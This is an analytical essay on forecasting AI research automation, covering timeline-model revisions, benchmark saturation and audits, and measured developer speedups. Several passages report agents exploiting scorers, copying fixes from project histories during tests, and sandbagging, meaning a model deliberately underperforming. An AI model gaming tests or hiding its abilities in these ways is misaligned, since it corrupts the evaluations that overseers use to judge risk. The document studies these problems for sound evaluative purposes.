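When titotal let the RE-Bench data determine the ceiling, U, the fitted curve had already nearly leveled off. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense because the reference solutions score 1.0. But they agreed that the forecast might be better without RE-Bench, since a modeler can extrapolate time horizons from the present without first guessing the horizon at saturation.

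Lifland had begun revising both methods in May 2025, following suggestions by Peter Johnson. The largest change allowed for software research getting harder as the easy improvements run out. It added 13 months to the horizon method's forecast and 8 months to that of benchmarks-and-gaps. After the May revision, Lifland's median was February 2029 for the horizon method and March 2030 for benchmarks-and-gaps. By the full reply in December, all the corrections had moved the horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%.

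The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, but they still disagree with titotal about how to use such a model. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The forecasters reply that people can't avoid guessing when advanced AI will arrive. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on it either way, and they think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

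### The AI Futures Model's version

The AI Futures Model, which replaced both methods in December 2025, also extrapolates the time horizon but uses effective compute in place of calendar time. The calculation has four steps:

1. The modelers start with METR's trend, which relates each system's time horizon to its release date.
2. They estimate how much effective compute grew over the same period, so that they can express the horizon as a function of effective compute.
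3. They extend that function to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute.
4. They use that point and present coding uplift to anchor the automation curve. The simulation then runs forward, with AI speeding up research, until effective compute gets there.

The distance to the automated coder, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, is

D = e × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

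where e is the number of orders of magnitude needed for the next doubling of the horizon, n is again the number of doublings, and d is now the ratio between the effective compute needed for one doubling and for the doubling before it. The modelers call d the "doubling difficulty growth factor". If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard and D is e × n. Lifland's median for d is 0.92, so each doubling takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude than the last.

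Suppose the present horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes half an order of magnitude of effective compute. If every later doubling takes the same amount (d = 1), a horizon of one month of work is 3.7 orders of magnitude away and a horizon of 125 years is 9.0 away. If each doubling takes 8% less than the one before (d = 0.92), those distances fall to 2.9 and 4.8. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the predicted dates would differ by up to six years, depending on d and the required horizon, which nobody can measure yet.

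The effect in the real model can be even larger, since varying d produces the range of 2028 to 2049 in Kwa's note for METR (2026). Kokotajlo tried a smaller change. He assumed that every doubling is equally hard and kept his other parameters fixed, which moved the model's date from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date became 2030.

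The required horizon is also hard to choose, which is why the modelers' range runs from a month to more than a century. The choice depends on whose completion times are used as the human baseline and on how much harder real work is than METR's tasks. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Measuring the present horizon more exactly would do little to reduce this uncertainty.

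Kwa's simpler model avoids these two parameters. According to METR, it gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder because it includes choosing experiments as well as implementing them. Kwa's model is easier to check, but its date still depends on how quickly automation rises with effective compute, which he could only estimate roughly.

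### The December 2025 revision

With median parameters, the AI Futures Model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The original horizon method had predicted January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with the constant one, so the new date is roughly three to five years later. The modelers divide the five-year difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
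| Smaller AI speedups before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | About 1 year |

The two years attributed to smaller speedups have two causes. The original model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency grew twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. In the new model, a constant speedup has less and less effect as improvements get harder to find. The original model also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the bug that titotal's check exposed, and the rest from an interpolation method that was too optimistic even without the bug.

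The modelers attribute only about 0.6 of the five years to new benchmark results, which showed the 80% horizon growing more slowly than they had expected. The rest came mainly from changes in how they modeled research and its inputs. Even perfectly accurate scores for every system might not have prevented the mistakes in the original forecast.

A modeler could make a similar error with the worked example. Suppose the modeler starts from its research uplift of 1.04 and uses 5 for the superhuman coder. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the geometric mean gives an uplift of 2.3, but interpolating only the part above 1 in the same way gives 1.4. Both curves pass through the same endpoints, so matching today's uplift does not show which one is right.

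### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was mid-2032, while the model with his parameters gave late 2030. He added time mainly to allow for mistakes he might have missed and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030, partly out of caution.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Kokotajlo later moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. They did so partly because they had switched to version 1.1 of METR's task suite. Forecasts can therefore shift with revisions to the benchmark as well as with changes in AI.

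The table shows the main changes in the published medians. "Overall" means the forecaster's own view after considering the model and everything else.

| Published | Forecaster | Method | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Horizon extension | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Benchmarks-and-gaps | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Overall | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
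| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Overall | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Overall | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| May 2025 | Lifland | Horizon extension | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| May 2025 | Lifland | Benchmarks-and-gaps | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Overall | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Overall | Automated coder | 2030 |
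| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Overall | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

Lifland's overall median moved from 2030 to mid-2032 during 2025, but the later date is for the automated coder, an easier milestone than the one he forecast earlier. His forecast for the same capability therefore moved by more than two years.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Its model can now estimate when the automated coder will arrive from the time horizon, coding uplift or revenue, with coding uplift given the most weight. The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder.

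All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The methods also share the model's assumptions about research and compute, so they are not independent forecasts.

Kokotajlo also compares actual progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, and the August update estimates that it has run at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, which Kokotajlo also considers, in early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario in which it arrives about 20 months after April 2025, since 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33. The calculation assumes that progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even though the scenario speeds up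 as AI contributes more to research. That may be too optimistic, because research uplift has lagged further behind the scenario than most other measures.

Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for the August update, considered the model too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree partly for reasons outside the model. In an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes much of the difference to intuition. Kokotajlo's intuition is that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer.

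Since August 2026, all these forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A takeoff model that needs an actual calendar date has to add time for regulation, voluntary pauses and other delays.

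## What a saturated benchmark does and does not show

The timeline in Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast starts when AI saturates RE-Bench. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. A near-perfect score gives a lower bound on a system's ability at the tested tasks but no upper bound, and the few remaining failures may be due to flaws in the tasks.

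### Lower bounds near the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close together but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, the leading models might all score about 40% until a new kind of model does much better.

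Their saturation index compares the spread of the top five scores with the noise in those scores:

S = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, Δ is the difference between them, and n is the number of tasks. An S close to 1 means Δ is small compared with the noise. The usual standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that huge benchmarks don't look unsaturated just because of their size.

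On CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks, the best score is 100% and the fifth best is 97.4%, a difference of one task. S is 0.85, which counts as high saturation, but dividing by n instead would give 0.36, which is only moderate. Akhtar and colleagues found that this choice barely changes how benchmarks rank, but only 18% of benchmarks keep the same label. They judged 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied to be saturated.

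Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in its best configuration, and Nadgir and colleagues give a 95% interval of 91% to 100% for its true success rate. If each task takes a person one hour, and success falls with task length as steeply as in the worked example, a true rate of 91% would mean a 50% time horizon of about 15 hours, and a rate of 100% would mean an infinite one. Even the 15-hour figure depends on the assumed steepness, which nobody can estimate from a test without failures.

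Each percentage point also represents a much larger gain in ability near the ceiling. With the same steepness, raising a score from 50% to 54% requires a time horizon 1.2 times as long, while raising it from 95% to 99% requires one almost seven times as long. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, four wrongly graded answers could hide that nearly sevenfold difference.

METR saw a milder version of this when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of the agent's failures came from tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools it did not have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the model's 50% horizon from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 28 minutes. METR examined only failed runs, which biases the correction upward. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

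### Four causes of a high score

A high score can have several causes, each of which leaves different evidence: the system has the skill, it saw the solutions in training (contamination), it exploited the scorer, or somebody selected the best of many attempts.

| Cause | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Real skill | The system does about as well on new tasks of the same kind | Write new tasks after the model's training has ended |
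| Contamination | The model solves tasks whose instructions omit something essential | Ask it for details of the solution that the instructions don't contain |
| Exploiting the scorer | Transcripts show the agent finding the answer or targeting the tests instead of doing the work | Close the loophole and run the test again |
| Selection | The score falls sharply when each task allows only one attempt | Report the average of single attempts |

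METR's evaluation contains an extreme case of selection. To find out how long a horizon its suite could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best agent it had ever tested on that task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, almost four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that came close to this with one attempt per task.

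Choosing a scaffold after seeing the results has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 82% and 90% on CORE-Bench v1.1 in three different scaffolds. Picking whichever scaffold worked on each task would give it 100%, but a laboratory can't make that choice without already knowing the answers.

### How CORE-Bench came to be solved

When CORE-Bench came out in 2024, the best accuracy on its hardest level was around 20%. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on that level using CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard scaffold. About a week later, Nicholas Carlini showed the maintainers that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code. They spent three days checking his results and correcting the grading, which raised the score to 95%. They then announced, "CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)."

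Of the 53-point increase, 36 points came from the scaffold and 17 from the grading. The model did not change. Someone who plotted only the published scores would have seen the largest jump in the benchmark's history and might have attributed it to a breakthrough in AI.

The grading errors had gone unnoticed because few agents got far enough to reveal them. The creators had run each study three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range they expected from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single value, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The maintainers marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct after checking them, and removed a task that needed a dataset no longer online.

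Rechecking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it. Nadgir and colleagues later examined the successes too, and so found tasks with shortcuts. On their corrected version of the benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent. Because the scores stayed high and the best agents also did well on tasks from other fields, real skill best explains most of the result.

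The skill is still narrow. CORE-Bench excludes studies that take more than 45 minutes to run, and agents only have to reproduce selected results. To test how much this skill helps researchers, Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment with 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Five researchers reproduced results with and without GPT-5.4. The work took 2.11 times as long without the agent. Apart from the initial setup, the agent handled 19 of the 25 assisted attempts by itself.

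Near-perfect benchmark scores thus coincided with roughly a doubling of speed on similar work. The real speedup may be larger, because a fifth of the unassisted attempts reached the three-hour limit, or smaller, because the participants had helped design the study and knew when they were using AI.

Agents with nearly perfect scores can still be hard to rely on. In repeated runs on CORE-Bench v1.1, five OpenAI agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A laboratory would therefore have to check every answer to catch the 7% that were wrong.

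### The SWE-bench audits

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising by early 2026, with the record going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

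The most common flaw was a test that required details the instructions never mentioned. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution failed if it used another name. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark (82 of 500). A model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score about 84%, so even a perfect programmer who followed only the instructions might not score much higher.

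But some models passed flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the instructions did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the instructions for at least some tasks.

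OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers working with AI agents had judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers had judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

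If 30% of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, but the best models scored 80%. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy, with tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this category, and their figures suggest a ceiling of about 75% even if models can pass all of those tasks. The remaining 5 points or so may come from lucky guesses or from knowing the solution.

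Agents can also look up the solution during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports a test by the coding-tool company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

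Tasks where the model copied a retrieved fix accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. A transcript that shows copying invalidates the result on that task but doesn't prove that the model lacked the skill to solve it.

### RE-Bench and AI 2027's expectations

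Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve that reaches RE-Bench saturation, an average score of 1.5, in 2026. It is unclear whether any system has reached that score. The highest published average appears to be the 1.27 that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 might score higher, given its 97% success rate in the Stanford AIMS Lab data, but a success rate can't be converted into a normalized average.

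Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected saturation a little later than the curve implied. In the summer of 2025, the median forecast for *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) was March 31, 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to October 2027. Only 13 people had taken part.

AI 2027's forecasters expected that agents at that point would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's researchers had a similar experience in 2026, when they often had to step in on four- to eight-hour tasks. But agents did much better than expected on software that is easy to check. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, cites demonstrations in which agents completed projects that would take people months to years.

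The capabilities therefore arrived roughly when the curve predicted, whether or not the score did. A modeler who waited for a published score of 1.5 before starting the rest of the forecast would start too late.

AI 2027 predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls the progress surprisingly slow. OpenAI's audit suggests that flawed tasks also contributed to the miss, because a model that solved every sound task and no flawed ones would score slightly below 85%. Flawed tasks can't explain the whole miss, though, since the best model was still about nine points below that score.

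### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

AI companies use these benchmarks in safety decisions as well as forecasts. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering tasks as a key component of the "Medium" level of risk from model autonomy. A low score on such tasks can help rule out a dangerous level of research automation, because an agent that can't fix a well-described bug in a small project can't run a laboratory's research. A high score doesn't establish that level of automation, because an agent can fix bugs perfectly and still be bad at choosing experiments or working without a scoring function.

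Failing a test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can automate research to a dangerous degree. A model with that ability would pass the test 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 50% of the time. Failing lowers the chance from 10% to 0.4%, while passing raises it only to 18%. If models without the ability improve until they pass 95% of the time, passing leaves the chance at about 10%, so a pass provides almost no evidence about whether a model has the ability.

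Errors that inflate a score do little harm when the purpose is to rule out a dangerous ability. If a model scores badly even though it saw some of the answers and had many attempts, the case against that ability is stronger. The serious problems are those that lower scores, namely broken tasks, a poor scaffold, and sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability).

When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it considered whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, make AI researchers more than ten times faster. METR treated benchmark performance as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents had rarely done as well in practice as on benchmarks. Even under aggressive assumptions, it projected a 50% time horizon of only 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours.

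METR then compared that horizon with what a tenfold speedup would require. People would have to spend less than a tenth of their former time on the work, but in some areas reviewing and correcting AI's code alone takes longer than that. Agents that failed at more than half of 20-hour tasks would need far too much supervision. METR concluded that a tenfold speedup was unlikely unless the trend suddenly broke.

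This conclusion depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that training had not encouraged the model to hide its abilities. It also dated quickly, because by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so any margin below 20 hours was small. That doesn't refute METR's projection, which covered only OpenAI's models and used an earlier task suite. In its report for February 2026, METR described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated. When an agent completes almost every available task, the results give no upper bound on its horizon to extrapolate from.

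A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold despite its high RE-Bench score. AI companies have begun to look for evidence outside public benchmarks. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tests, and it has published results from its own researchers' tasks. Anthropic has surveyed employees about how much faster they work with AI. Unlike a test, a survey can detect an acceleration only after people have started using the model.

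### The case for taking saturation seriously

A solved benchmark can still be evidence of real progress. The simplest explanation for fast saturation is that AI improves quickly, and some evidence supports this. If memorized answers were the main cause, benchmarks with private test data should take longer to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping the data private made little difference, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, around the time METR's horizon trend accelerated.

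Forecasters who know the problems with benchmarks have also underestimated progress. Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and that estimate is noisy enough that the true horizon could just as easily have been longer.

Skeptics about benchmarks can also make their position impossible to test, if they decide each time a benchmark is solved that it never measured anything important. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people may expect advanced AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks reveal little about how close it is. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. The view that benchmarks reveal little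 is still reasonable, and much of the evidence on real work supports it.

The solution is to name in advance a result that would be convincing. It could be an agent writing a paper that experts would accept, or maintainers merging AI-written patches as often as human-written ones. Research taste is a current example, since many forecasters expect it to remain a bottleneck after coding no longer is one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 performed on a par with expert humans at research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. Anyone who thinks this result is unimportant because the answers were verifiable should say now what kind of test would be enough.

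In a takeoff model, fast saturation helps estimate how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The modeler first has to subtract the part of the score increase that came from scaffolds, grading and leaked answers. That part was substantial on CORE-Bench.

### Combining benchmarks on one scale

One remedy for saturation is to join many benchmarks into a single scale, so that harder tests take over as easier ones fill up. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

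p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The statistician estimates all of these together from a large table of scores. Two models don't need to have taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

The formula also limits the influence of saturated benchmarks, because the information a score gives about C is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). A score of 99% gives about 1/25 as much information as a score of 50%. CORE-Bench could still help place 2024 models on the scale, with harder tests used for 2026 models.

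In an index that combines many benchmarks, the newest models' scores depend on the few benchmarks they have not yet mastered. If those contain leaked answers or broken tasks, the errors carry over into the index. The index also measures general capability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much research coding they can automate.

The AI Futures Project uses the index as a substitute for effective compute. It assumes a straight line between the index and the logarithm of effective compute, and fixes the line with two numbers from August 2026, a level of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. One can write this as

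ECI = 161 + (15 / g) × log₁₀(E / E₀)

where E₀ is effective compute in August 2026 and g is its current growth in orders of magnitude per year.

Suppose an automated coder needs 2.9 orders of magnitude more effective compute, as in an earlier example. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is 1 and the milestone lies at an index of about 205. If it grows thirtyfold a year, g is about 1.5, and the milestone lies at about 190 and arrives almost a year sooner. The modeler cannot determine the right value of g from the index, and estimating it is the hardest part of the conversion.

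The AI Futures Project still has a good reason to use the index. Effective compute includes software efficiency, which nobody can define without a measure of capability, and an index based on many benchmarks is a better measure than any single test.

The straight line is less certain. When the index began rising twice as fast in 2024, either effective compute also began growing twice as fast, or each tenfold increase in effective compute began adding more points. The forecasters' line allows only the first explanation. The forecasters fix the line to the present level and growth rate, so it will match today's data even if the second explanation is correct. A better test would be to fit the line to models released before 2024 and compare it with later ones, using estimates of effective compute that aren't derived from the index.

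## Checking the estimate against measured speedups

A modeler can test the whole conversion by comparing its result with direct measurements of how much faster people work with AI. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Such evidence now exists, but much of it is biased in a known direction, and different measurements apply to different steps of the conversion.

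### Randomized trials

METR has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned for their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and they recorded how long each one took. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84.

METR (2026) published results from the second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% (an uplift of 1.22) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% (an uplift of 1.04) for the 47 new ones. The intervals for uplift are 0.92 to 1.61 for the returning developers and 0.92 to 1.18 for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

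To compare a benchmark estimate with these results, a modeler has to use an AI model from the same period. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR evaluated in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2.7 hours. With the worked example's steepness and mix of task lengths, it would complete 34% of the engineering hours. If half of its passing work is usable, that falls to 17%, and Amdahl's law gives a coding uplift of 1.21, or 1.09 after subtracting review time. Both numbers are close to the trial's results. Without the correction for unusable work, the uplift would be 1.52, which is well above the interval for the new developers but inside the interval for the original ones.

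This mildly supports the correction, and the support would be stronger if METR trusted the trial more. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their recorded times unreliable.

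Suppose, for example, that AI makes the submitted tasks 1.05 times faster and the withheld ones five times faster, and that the withheld tasks would take a fifth of the developers' hours without AI. The trial would measure an uplift of 1.05, while the true figure would be 1.25. METR considers its result a likely lower bound and only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers, using values deliberately chosen to favor AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

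### Surveys

People report much larger gains than the trials measured. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times faster at their tasks. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. In one version, METR asked how many months the same person would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work. In another, it asked how many copies of that person, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

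The value questions are better for a takeoff model, because answers about speed also count work that nobody would have done without AI. But even the value answers are probably too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know about these problems, gave the lowest answers of any group.

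Anthropic's surveys of its staff show the fastest growth. According to the AI Futures Project, the reported uplift rose from 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The first number is the median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the second is the geometric mean from a Slack poll of 130 people, so part of the increase may come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently.

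METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It recommends that future surveys ask managers, who have to decide whether the tools are worth their cost, about the value their staff produce.

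### Company indices and thresholds

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

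In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the figures describe who does the work, and a modeler can't calculate a speedup from them without knowing how much human time the work still takes. Entering 26% into Amdahl's law as the automated share would give a speedup of 1.35x, and 90% would give 10x.

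Suppose the percentages are shares of the hours people would need without AI, with 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and 10% below that. Suppose also that supervising AL4 work takes a fifth of the original time. If AL3 work takes 60% of the original time, labor becomes 1.9 times as productive. If it takes 90%, labor becomes only 1.4 times as productive. The index would be far more useful for takeoff models if Anthropic also published the human hours that remain at each level.

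Anthropic's safety assessments address the last part of the conversion, the overall pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is double the 2018–2024 pace.

### Why the measurements can all be right

A company's staff can report a fourfold gain even when the pace of AI progress has far less than doubled. If coding is half of research labor and becomes four times faster, research labor produces between 1.6 and 2 times as much, depending on how well coding substitutes for other work. Even with Greenblatt's high labor exponent of 0.55, software research then goes at most 1.46 times faster. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of at most 1.23.

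Anthropic's staff may not have been thinking only of coding when they answered. If the fourfold gain applies to all research labor, the same calculation gives 2.14 for software research and 1.57 for overall progress, which is still less than double. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x, which the AI Futures Project cites, is also for research labor as a whole.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures | Likely error |
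|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | 1.04x and 1.22x | Coding uplift on tasks people submitted | Too low |
| METR's survey | 1.4x to 2x in value, 3x in speed | Individual productivity | Too high |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 1.25x, then 4x | Coding, or all research labor | Too high |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 1.7x | Research labor | Unknown |
| Automation Index | 26% led by AI | Division of work between people and AI | Too high if read as the automated share |
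| Anthropic's July assessment | Less than 2x | Overall AI progress | Unknown, and judged by the company itself |

Compatible numbers can still be inaccurate. A modeler can test them by calculating what one implies about another. For example, Kokotajlo estimates present coding uplift at 2x. If AI sped up only coding, research labor would produce 1.33 to 1.41 times as much, which is less than Greenblatt's 1.7. Reaching 1.7 would require AI to also make the non-coding half of the job nearly 1.5 times faster, which is a lot given the poor judgment that agents showed in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Either AI helps considerably with the rest of research, coding uplift is above 2x, or 1.7 is too high.

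### What to revise when the numbers disagree

When an estimate disagrees with a measurement, the modeler should find the step that was wrong rather than multiply the final answer by whatever factor makes it fit. Which step was wrong affects the forecast, because an error in how much code is usable may disappear as models improve, while a shortage of experiment compute may get worse. To find the step, the modeler should start with the measurement closest to the benchmark score and work forward until the estimated and measured values diverge.

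If agents succeed less often on real tasks than predicted, as in OpenAI's data, the correction for real work is too small. If they succeed as often as predicted but save engineers less time than predicted, the problem is probably in review, repair or adoption. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. A higher benchmark score should then raise uplift very little until the company can review code faster.

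Measured uplift may also exceed the estimate because agents save time on tasks they can't finish, or because people have switched to tasks that suit AI, which raises speed more than value. If the survey asked about speed, the modeler should look for a question about value before changing anything.

If coding uplift matches but research uplift doesn't, the score and the automated share are probably fine, and the modeler should revise the share of time spent coding or the labor exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which is an easy way to learn about the exponent. An answer of 1.2 times as much progress with twice the researchers implies an exponent of about 0.26.

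Finally, the estimate may match the current measured speedup but not its growth. Greenblatt expects that very high performance on easily checked software tasks would by default speed up AI companies only moderately, because they would quickly hit another bottleneck. If scores on such tasks rise sharply and uplift barely increases, the modeler should lower the estimate of how fast automation rises with effective compute, at least for research work.

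### Forecasting from uplift

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given coding uplift more weight than the time horizon, mainly because the uplift required for an automated coder is much less uncertain than the required horizon. The forecasters also expect uplift to grow at a steadier exponential rate as effective compute rises, so the result depends less on how much the trend accelerates. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, though. Kwa had argued in February that even rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter intervals than time horizons.

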